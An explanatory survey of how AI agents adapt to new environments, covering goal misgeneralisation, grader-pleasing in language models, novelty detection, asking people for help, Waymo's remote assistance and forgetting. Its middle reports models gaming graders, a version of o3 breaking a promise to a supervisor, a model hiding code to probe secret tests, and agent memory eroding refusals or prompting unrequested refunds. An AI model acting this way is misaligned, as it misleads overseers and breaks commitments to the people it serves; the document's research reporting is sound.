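| | True total | Inferred total |
|---|---|---|
| Old warehouse, push left (van) | 1 | 1 |
| Old warehouse, push right (bin) | 0 | 0 |
| New warehouse, push left (bin) | 0 | 1 |
| New warehouse, push right (van) | 1 | 0 |

With the inferred reward, an agent that learns perfectly in the new warehouse throws every parcel away.

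The remedy is to make the inferred reward depend only on the state, so that it can reward a parcel being in the van but not a push to the left. Fu and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition on the dynamics, a state-only reward that explains the demonstrations in one environment gives the right policy under all other dynamics too. They also proved the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. The method can recover the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states this condition.

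Their method trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to make the two harder to distinguish. Inside the classifier is the expression

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

in which h absorbs the shaping and g is the reward to carry over. In tests where the dynamics changed considerably, rewards learned this way still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, and methods that ignored shaping failed.

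In these experiments, Fu and colleagues took their demonstrations from policies they had trained on the true reward. People are less consistent, so the same method might recover a worse reward from demonstrations by warehouse staff. A state-only reward also can't penalize an action directly, so if the customer objects to rough handling, someone has to make sure that the state includes a measure of it.

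### Skills that transfer with the wrong goal

Even a correct reward in training doesn't guarantee that the agent will pursue the same goal elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

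When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which they define as getting little of the intended reward in a new environment while behaving more like an agent pursuing some goal than like an untrained policy. An operator can usually see when a robot has lost its skills in new surroundings, but a robot that uses its skills for a different goal may look fine until somebody checks its work.

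An agent can collect many coins by accident. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who saw only the 59.13% figure might conclude that the agent had partly learned to seek coins.

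In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But to make such a change, someone must first notice that two things always coincide in training. If every recorded carton has its barcode on the left and the manual next to the barcode, an engineer may never think to turn a few cartons round.

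It is also hard to guess which of two coinciding features an agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In the mazes used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), shape usually mattered more than colour.

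Brown and Young studied what happens when an agent learns one goal and then another, as in transfer learning. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Most agents trained in two stages, with a different object in each. Every agent then chose between two objects in 276 pairings. A single score per object correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs that were not used to calculate the scores.

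Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals did share a feature, its value grew at the expense of the others. An agent that learned to reach red crosses and then black crosses would value crosses highly and black much less. These are small networks in toy mazes, and a large pretrained model may behave differently. But the result suggests being careful with fine-tuning, because an agent can do well on the new task with a goal that still comes partly from the old one, and nobody would notice until it met a situation where the two goals conflicted.

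### Learning to please the grader

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which could not know that people wanted the coin, a modern language model often knows what people want, and it may also know that something will grade its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the term *reward-seeking* for how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

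This is hard to measure, because a model that wants to help and a model that wants a high score behave the same whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Telling the model in a prompt that its grader has odd tastes doesn't work well either, since a capable model may recognise a test. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one version, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is the difference

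R(grader wants f, users want not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, users want f),

where R is how often the model's code has feature f. Setting the two against each other matters. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a helpful model might assume that users shared it.

As a check, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the measure could identify that party. It mostly could, except with a model trained to please users. That model still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, possibly because the original model already did.

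They then applied the measure to four stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader. The increase was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others, including a set of ordinary programming exercises. Little changed when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leaders, or between either of them and the law, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

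In one honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one example, the late version wrote in its reasoning that OpenAI's leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure. It then predicted that the grader would check only the software tests, and broke the promise. So this model could infer the intention. A similar gap appeared in a second test, about falsifying reports.

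The percentages depend on invented beliefs and on models that OpenAI never released in this form, so they don't measure how often a finished product breaks promises. The size of the effect also varies between models. Training that rewards cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one open model, gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another, Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not reproduce the main finding. That was a course project on one model, but it is a good reason not to assume the o3 result holds for all models.

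However, newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

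### Why more varied training may not help

In CoinRun, more varied training corrected the agent's goal because it separated the coin from the right-hand wall. But a grader is present in every training environment and by definition its score always matches the reward, so adding environments can't separate the score from the reward.

More variety may even favour reward-seeking, though this is still a hypothesis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

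An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, puts forward the hypothesis about variety and uses a simple model to show how it could come true. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about its grader in an attempt. Its expected reward is

p × q + (1 − p) × k,

where q is its average reward when it reasons this way and k its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. If p, q and k each follow an S-shaped logistic curve, training pushes p up at a rate of p(1 − p)(q − k) and pushes k up at a rate of (1 − p)k(1 − k).

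If p is 1%, q is 0.7 and k is 0.5, then in a single environment the habit of reasoning about the grader grows at a rate of about 0.002 and the specific skill at about 0.25, which is 125 times as fast. The skill soon overtakes q, and reasoning about the grader no longer helps. If the same amount of training is divided between 100 environments, each specific skill gets a hundredth of the practice, so its rate falls to about 0.0025. The habit's rate is still 0.002 if it carries over fully from one environment to the next, so the two grow at nearly the same speed. With more environments, the habit grows faster.

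This assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage at the start, that the habit transfers well, and that the other skills hardly transfer. The essay calls some of its simplifications unrealistic. One commenter notes that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. That seems the most important objection, because pretraining is meant to supply skills that transfer. If a model can already read a specification carefully in any environment, reasoning about the grader may not help it much.

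Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also considers it far from certain that such motives will arise. It suggests *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to defy instructions. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy that can still generalise badly. The developer of an invoice agent could more directly close the gap between what the test accepts and what the developer intends, for instance by having an accountant review some of the accepted entries. This review would take some of the human time that the system was built to save.

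## Detecting a changed environment and deciding when to ask a person

An agent can have the right goal and still fail because something it relied on has changed. Suppose an accounting program gets an update and now reads dates with the month first. The agent that enters invoices keeps entering the day first, so it types 03/04 for 3 April, and the program records 4 March without an error message. Nobody told the agent about the update, so it has to find out for itself or tell someone that something looks wrong.

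### From meeting a change to dealing with it

The agent *meets* the change when it types the first date. It has to *recognise* something unexpected, such as a new invoice that appears as a month overdue. To *diagnose* the problem, it has to work out that the day and the month have swapped. It can then *revise* its plan by typing dates the other way round and correcting the entries it has made since the update. If it can't find the cause, or has no permission to fix it, it should *ask* a person.

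Researchers in *open-world learning*, the study of agents that meet situations nobody prepared them for, had already divided the problem into detecting a novelty, diagnosing it and changing behaviour. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Successful Strategies Fail* that much of this research used robots, simulations and games, often with an explicit model of the world and a separate component for each step. The research also established that what counts as novel depends on the agent and its task. For example, the new date format matters to an agent that types dates but not to one that picks them from a calendar.

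### Breaking one assumption on purpose

Singh and colleagues tested language models that work through a computer's command line. Their automated method, AGNI (assumption-guided novelty injection), starts from successful attempts because changing a random setting could make the task impossible, or the agent might never touch that setting.

GPT-5.5 first tries a task eight times. The same model then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions they relied on, such as having permission to write to a certain folder. AGNI breaks one of these assumptions by changing what the agent observes, which tools work, what the agent is allowed to do, or what effects its commands have. The instruction and the grader stay the same.

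AGNI keeps a change only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts. GPT-5.5 also reads those attempts to check that every success dealt with the change and that it didn't try to cheat the grader in any of them.

The *adaptation gap* is the success rate in the usual environment minus the rate in the changed one. Seven models made five attempts at each task in three collections. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% in the first collection, from 63.6% to 37.6% in the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% in the third. The table gives the results for the first collection, which has 140 pairs of tasks.

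| Model | Usual (%) | Changed (%) | Gap (points) | Changed-task attempts that repeated a failed approach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 15.2 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 27.8 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 40.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 28.1 |

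Success on the usual tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the usual environment but scored more than 12 points below both after a change. Longer reasoning often helped, though Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at low reasoning effort and 61.9% at high effort.

These gaps don't measure how often an ordinary software update would break an agent, because AGNI picks changes that defeat a working strategy and the researchers selected the test pairs to cover a range of difficulty. GPT-5.5 had to solve every changed task at least once during construction, which may favour it slightly. All seven models are behind today's best, so the absolute figures are probably out of date.

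### Where agents get stuck

To find out where attempts failed, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the steps of each attempt. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause more often than Grok-4.20 (78.5% versus 55.3%) and successfully revised its plan more often (77.5% versus 47.1%).

Diagnosis seems to matter even when an agent finds a way around the obstacle. GPT-5.5 completed the task 96% of the time when it diagnosed the problem before revising its plan, and 68% of the time when it revised without a diagnosis. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 64% and 20%. Easier tasks may account for some of the difference, since the cause of the obstacle is probably easier to find in them.

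In one task, the agent had to count the log-file lines that contained ERROR, WARNING or INFO. AGNI had stored the files in a text encoding that puts an extra byte between letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini flagged the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the bytes and decoded the files before counting again. GPT-5.5, the better model on average, also flagged the zeros in one of its attempts, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported that the words did not occur.

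A change like this produces no error message, so the agent has to check its own results to discover it. In the Apple experiments, agents with records of past successes had a habit of skipping checks, which is therefore more dangerous after an update.

The researchers also tried adding a statement of the change to the instruction, without advice on how to respond. They measured the share of the gap that this recovered:

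(success with the change stated − success without) / adaptation gap.

The models averaged 71.7%, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1%. If the accounting program's maker publishes a list of changes, someone could pass it to the agent in a minute, or a program could do so automatically. If nobody knows about the change, a person would first have to diagnose it, which was supposed to be the agent's job.

### Training on changed environments

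Further training on ordinary tasks made a small model better at those tasks but not much better at coping with change. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. They also tried ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. The last column of the table shows success on changed tasks divided by success on ordinary ones.

| Training | Usual (%) | Changed (%) | Gap (points) | Share retained |
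|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks changed | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 49% |
| The same, with a purpose stated for each action | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 59% |

With ordinary GRPO, the gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points even though the model solved more of the changed tasks than before. The share of its success that survived a change stayed at about 20%, so training had not made the model more fragile. With ECHO, that share nearly doubled, possibly because a model that can predict the terminal's output can more easily notice when the output is wrong.

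Replacing half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half raised success on new changed tasks from 11.1% to 29.5%, without lowering success on the usual ones. Then training the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised success on the changed tasks to 37.9%. On the second, harder collection, training on changed tasks raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%, so the skill doesn't transfer easily to much harder work.

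Directly rewarding behaviour that looked right was less successful. With a reward for diagnosing a failure and trying new fixes, the agent labelled an action as a diagnosis or a revision soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But its success rate on the changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%, and the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%.

GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the 4,000 changed training tasks, so people didn't have to design each one, but they still had to build the pipeline and the graders. This training prepares an agent for surprises in general, but a person might still have to help with a particular one.

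### When a question is worth the interruption

None of the agents in these tests could ask a person. An agent in a real warehouse usually could, but somebody has to decide when it should ask.

The simplest rule is a *confidence threshold*. Let p be the probability that the agent's planned action is right, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of asking, all of which an operator can express in minutes of work. Going ahead has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. If the person always knows the answer, the agent should ask when (1 − p)L is greater than c, or

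p < 1 − c/L.

If a question takes c = 1 minute and a badly packed carton takes L = 20 minutes to fix, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%, assuming the person always answers correctly. If the person is right with probability h, the threshold falls to h − c/L, so with h = 97% the agent should ask only when its confidence is below 92%.

The rule depends on p being calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the actions to which the agent assigns a 95% probability are right. A language model's raw probabilities may not be calibrated. *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) addressed this with a method called KnowNo. A language model proposes several next steps for a robot and gives each a probability. KnowNo then uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets the cut-off from past cases with known answers.

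For each of n *calibration cases*, a person states the right option, and the case gets the score

s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the right option).

A high score means the model gave the right answer a low probability. To allow an error rate of ε, KnowNo sorts the scores in ascending order and sets q to the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The robot then keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

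For example, with 19 calibration cases and ε = 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 20%. For one order, the model gives 55% to putting the manual beside the product, 35% to putting it on top and less than 10% to everything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks a person. If the first option had 90%, the robot would go ahead without asking.

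The set contains the right option in at least 90% of new cases on average. If the new case and the 19 old ones all come from the same source, the new case's score is equally likely to be in any of the 20 ranked positions, so it has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18. The 90% figure holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a worse model tends to leave more options in the set, so the agent asks more questions.

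The argument fails when the new case comes from a different source, as it does after an unannounced change. Suppose 40% of orders now come from new customers with unusual wishes, and the set contains the right option for only 30% of those orders. Across all orders, the set then contains the right option 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% of the time, not 90%. If the model is confidently wrong about the new customers, the set will often contain a single wrong option, and the robot won't ask.

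People can restore the guarantee by labelling new calibration cases from the changed environment. For an error rate of ε, the formula needs at least 1/ε − 1 cases, which is 9 for 10% and 99 for 1%. With more cases, the result depends less on luck. But somebody first has to know that the environment has changed, so conformal prediction is better suited to handling ambiguous instructions in a familiar environment than to detecting a changed one. An agent also needs checks that don't depend on its confidence, such as reading back a date it has saved.

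### Remembering what people corrected

An agent that doesn't remember people's answers will ask the same questions again. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could learn from the corrections people make during ordinary work. Thirty people each did 20 tasks, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. They could send the agent messages, change its plan, edit its work directly and adjust a list of criteria for a good result. A language model also updated this list based on what people did.

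Ten people worked with an agent that turned their corrections into notes and reusable procedures in its context. Another ten worked with an agent that changed its weights, and the last ten had an agent that didn't adapt. The weight updates used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Here the preferred answer was the final version of the work, and the other was the agent's first draft. If each answer's probability has changed by some factor since the start of the update, training reduces

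−log σ(β log(factor for the final version / factor for the first draft)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β is a constant. At the start both factors are 1 and σ gives 0.5. If the final version has become twice as probable and the first draft half as probable, then with β = 1 the value is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The person never has to choose between drafts, because correcting the work already shows which version is better.

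The researchers scored the agent's first draft of each task before the person had helped with it. The figures are the percentage of that person's criteria that the draft met.

| | First draft without adaptation | First draft with adaptation | After the person's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, learning in context | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Charts, learning in context | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 |
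| Abstracts, learning in weights | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 |
| Charts, learning in weights | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 |

The largest gain was 12.1 points, for charts with weight updates. The paper's abstract reports this as a 20.9% relative gain, but the scores in the table imply 17.5%. In every row, the adapted agent's first draft made up about half of the difference between an unadapted draft and the corrected work. On 30 new tasks of the same kinds, the gains were 2.2 to 5.0 points.

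The agent learned more from people's direct edits than from their messages. In a separate comparison on charts, learning from messages alone raised the score from 66.4% to 68.0%, while learning from everything people did raised it to 75.6%. So an operator who fixes a mistake in the usual way may give the agent better information than one who stops to explain it. The agents picked up about 70% of what people wanted in format and terminology, but only 42% to 43% of what they wanted in how an abstract framed its problem and how specific it was.

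Wang and colleagues don't report how many minutes people spent on each session, so the study can't show whether the better drafts saved time. Its agents also adapted to one person at a time. About 69% of each person's criteria were shared with most of the other users, but combining what several agents had learned gave mixed results. For abstracts, merging their notes lowered the score by 2.7 points, while averaging their weight changes raised it by 1.0. Each new user may therefore have to repeat some corrections that others have already made.

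### Driverless cars that ask for advice

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, runs a large system in which machines ask people for help. When it enters a city, according to Waymo (2025), it compares the car's driving with a proven baseline, looks for unusual local features and adjusts the software where necessary. The Decoder reports that the company also prepares for situations its cars have never met by generating them in a simulator. This resembles training on AGNI's changed tasks, and it means people don't have to wait for each rare event to happen on a real road.

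When a self-driving car is unsure what to do, it can request advice from a remote assistant. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants don't drive or continuously watch the cars. They answer the car's questions, and its software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,800 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, including the time assistants spend waiting but excluding cleaning, repairs and engineering.

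Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars ask. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to say. It also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the mistake. The h in the threshold rule is therefore less than 100%, and it can be lower still when the assistant sees only what the car's cameras show.

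Asking a person can cause delays when many cars ask at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the traffic jams. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a fault in the cars' software.

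Staffing for the average number of questions is not enough if one change affects the whole fleet. Suppose 70 assistants each need half a minute per answer. They can answer 140 questions a minute, which may be plenty on a normal day. If 700 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes. Each car can then expect a longer wait, so the confidence threshold for asking should fall. In the packing example, if a question takes ten minutes instead of one, the robot should ask only when its confidence is below 47%. For a car, though, a wrong guess may do far too much harm to allow this.

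The problem can also get worse when cars are stuck together. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked others, which is hard to resolve if assistants handle each car separately. Waymo's remedy was to tell its cars when the region has a power cut so they can act more decisively. Waymo is in effect telling the agent what has changed, as in the AGNI experiment, and one message to the fleet can replace thousands of separate questions.

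Road works on freeways have been harder for Waymo's cars. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars drove into construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 News. It resumed the rides later that year. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding of an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other cities too.

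The published accounts don't establish whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and chose the wrong response, or whether any car asked for help. If a car mistook a closed lane for an open one, extra staff would not have helped, because assistants only answer questions. The car would have needed better detection or an outside warning, such as a reliable map of current road works.

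Waymo's cars can have a low crash rate overall and still fail repeatedly in one rare situation, as in these incidents. The company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over its driverless miles, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That figure is an average over mostly familiar roads, and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't affect it, even though the same failure could injure a road worker the next time.

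Before freeways reopen to the cars, the regulator wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

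## Testing the adapted agent before relying on it

A warehouse that has adapted a box-packing robot to pack bags needs to test it before letting it work unsupervised. The tests should show whether the adaptation helped, whether the robot can still pack boxes, and whether it still stops when it should.

### Comparing it with an agent that never saw the source

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define negative transfer by comparing a training method with itself. If A is the method, S the source data, T the target data and R the resulting error in the target, then

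negative transfer gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)),

where ∅ means that the method gets no source data. A positive gap means that the source did harm. If a robot that learned on boxes drops 12% of bags, and one trained only on the same bag recordings drops 9%, the gap is three points. Both robots must use the same method, because otherwise the difference might have nothing to do with the source.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used product pictures from Amazon to help a network recognise objects in camera photographs. They deliberately made the source data worse by adding noise to some pictures and giving some random labels. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

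| Chance of noise, and of a random label | No target labels | 10% of target photos labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −28.4 | 4.6 |
| 70% | −17.2 | 1.2 | 18.8 |
| 90% | −9.7 | 18.4 | 23.2 |

The source did more harm when it was less like the target and when more target labels were available. Without any target labels, the alternative was little better than guessing, so even a very bad source helped. An agent with no data from its new task will therefore nearly always pass this test, so passing proves little. The operator also needs a fixed standard, such as the share of bags that someone has to repack.

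Wrong labels seem to be more harmful than unfamiliar images. When the researchers added noise to every source picture but left the labels correct, the source pictures still helped, although they tested this only on two very similar sets of photographs.

Their remedy is to weight each source example by D/(1 − D), where D is a network's estimate of the probability that the example and its label come from the target. An example with D = 0.5 counts fully, and one with D = 0.2 counts a quarter as much. In the 90% row, with 30% of the target photos labelled, this raised accuracy from 51.3% to 80.6%, just above the 79.7% reached without the source data. Weighting works less well when labels are scarce. With a 30% chance of damage and 10% of photos labelled, it reached 60.7%, while removing exactly the damaged examples, which requires somebody who knows which ones they are, reached 85.4%.

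If an agent learns through memory, an engineer can easily check whether the memory helps by switching it off, as in CL-Bench, or by comparing the agent with a copy that never kept any. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons for nine ways of reusing experience in simulated trading. On new episodes similar to the earlier ones, seven of the nine did better on average than an agent that kept nothing. When the opponents or the form of the observations changed, only four did. Some differences were small, but the results suggest that engineers should also test agents under changed conditions, which a program such as AGNI can generate.

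### Running the old tasks again

Training a robot to handle bags can make it worse at handling boxes, which it had already learned. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Testing the robot only on bags doesn't reveal the problem, so somebody has to keep a set of old tasks and rerun them after the adaptation.

Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate given answers or demonstrations. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They made dozens of versions so they could compare models that were equally good at the new task. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

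Forgetting depended on how far the model's behaviour on the new task had drifted from the original. The measure of drift, averaged over the new task's inputs, is

Σₐ π_before(a) log(π_before(a)/π_after(a)).

Suppose a robot initially grips a bag by the side 50% of the time, by a corner 30% and by the handle 20%, and the side grip fails. Reinforcement learning makes the robot's own successful grips more likely, which roughly preserves the ratio between the other two. The robot might end up using the side grip 1% of the time, the corner 59.4% and the handle 39.6%, a drift of 1.6 (measured as the KL divergence of the old probabilities from the new, in nats). If a person demonstrates only the handle grip, imitation might lead to 1%, 1% and 98%, a drift of 2.7. Both robots succeed equally often, but the second has changed more.

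Drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy test with handwritten digits, and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the correct digit labels closest to the original model's behaviour, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on the data rather than the algorithm. A model that trained only on its own correct answers did about as well as one that also learned from its mistakes. A warehouse whose robot already succeeds fairly often could therefore fine-tune it on its own successes, which takes less human work than new demonstrations and may protect its old skills better.

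Reinforcement learning alone may not keep a robot from forgetting earlier tasks. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained large robot models on one simulated task after another. With reinforcement learning and LoRA, success on earlier tasks fell by less than two percentage points on average, and in some runs it rose. The loss grew to 79 points with supervised fine-tuning, 41 without LoRA and 11 with a much smaller network. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting on real robots after supervised fine-tuning on one task after another. Mixing in recordings of old tasks helped, and a warehouse that has kept its old demonstrations can do this without recording anything new.

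Newer tests with more varied tasks are less favourable to reinforcement learning. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that reads images and text on five recent tasks, one after another, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. GSPO in the table is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the paper's own method. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

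| Training | Each task just after learning it | The same tasks at the end | General tests (59.5 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

After each task, CPO marks the weights that changed most. During later tasks, it adds a penalty proportional to how far those weights move, so it doesn't need data from earlier tasks. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final score of only 56.2%.

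Luo and colleagues argue that drift on the new task predicts forgetting well only if the old and new inputs are similar. In their experiments, penalising that drift slowed learning and didn't reliably protect performance on the old tasks. A small drift is therefore encouraging, but the agent still needs to be tested again on the old tasks.

Agents that learn through memory can also lose skills, and an average across runs may hide the loss. Lin and colleagues tested nine methods. With one of them, SkillOpt, agents lost more of an earlier skill than an agent without memory did, and nearly all of the extra loss came from the worst tenth of runs. A company that uses such a method in ten warehouses might see no problem in nine of them.

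An agent may also lose information that nobody else can supply. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) examined agents that rewrote their own instructions for 30 rounds without feedback. In a sample of 20 tasks, the agents lost items that the model didn't already know 49.5 percentage points more often than other items. A warehouse agent would therefore be more likely to lose a note that one customer wants the manual on top than general advice on folding bags. The old tasks in the test should include unusual ones like this.

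### Checking that it still refuses

An invoice agent should stop when a familiar supplier has a new bank account. After adaptation, its accuracy on normal invoices doesn't show whether it still stops in such cases. Somebody has to test it with requests that it should refuse or question, both before and after the adaptation.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's refusals, though less than harmful data does. Researchers have since found similar effects in agents that learn during use. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent build up a memory of strategies from ordinary software problems, without changing the model's weights. After three rounds, the agent refused 54.4% of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4%, and fully carried out 20.6% of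 them, up from 0.6%.

Memories from harmless tasks can make an agent more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents only such memories. GPT-4o's compliance with harmful browser requests rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 22%. The longer prompt doesn't seem to have caused this by distracting the models from their safety instructions, because the rates were 38% and 17% when the researchers replaced the memories with equally long extra instructions. The memories describe how to get things done and rarely when to stop, so they probably make the agent more inclined to act. The effect was worse when the agent retrieved more memories. These models are well behind today's best, which may be less susceptible.

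Adding memories of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then did worse on harmless tasks. A safety test therefore needs both harmful and harmless requests. For example, an invoice agent that questions every supplier would pass a test made only of suspicious invoices, but its operator would have to answer unnecessary questions about legitimate ones.

The damage can also look like good service. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that offered unrequested refunds after its memory had linked refunds with satisfied customers. A grader that only counts satisfied customers would pass this agent.

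### How many runs are enough

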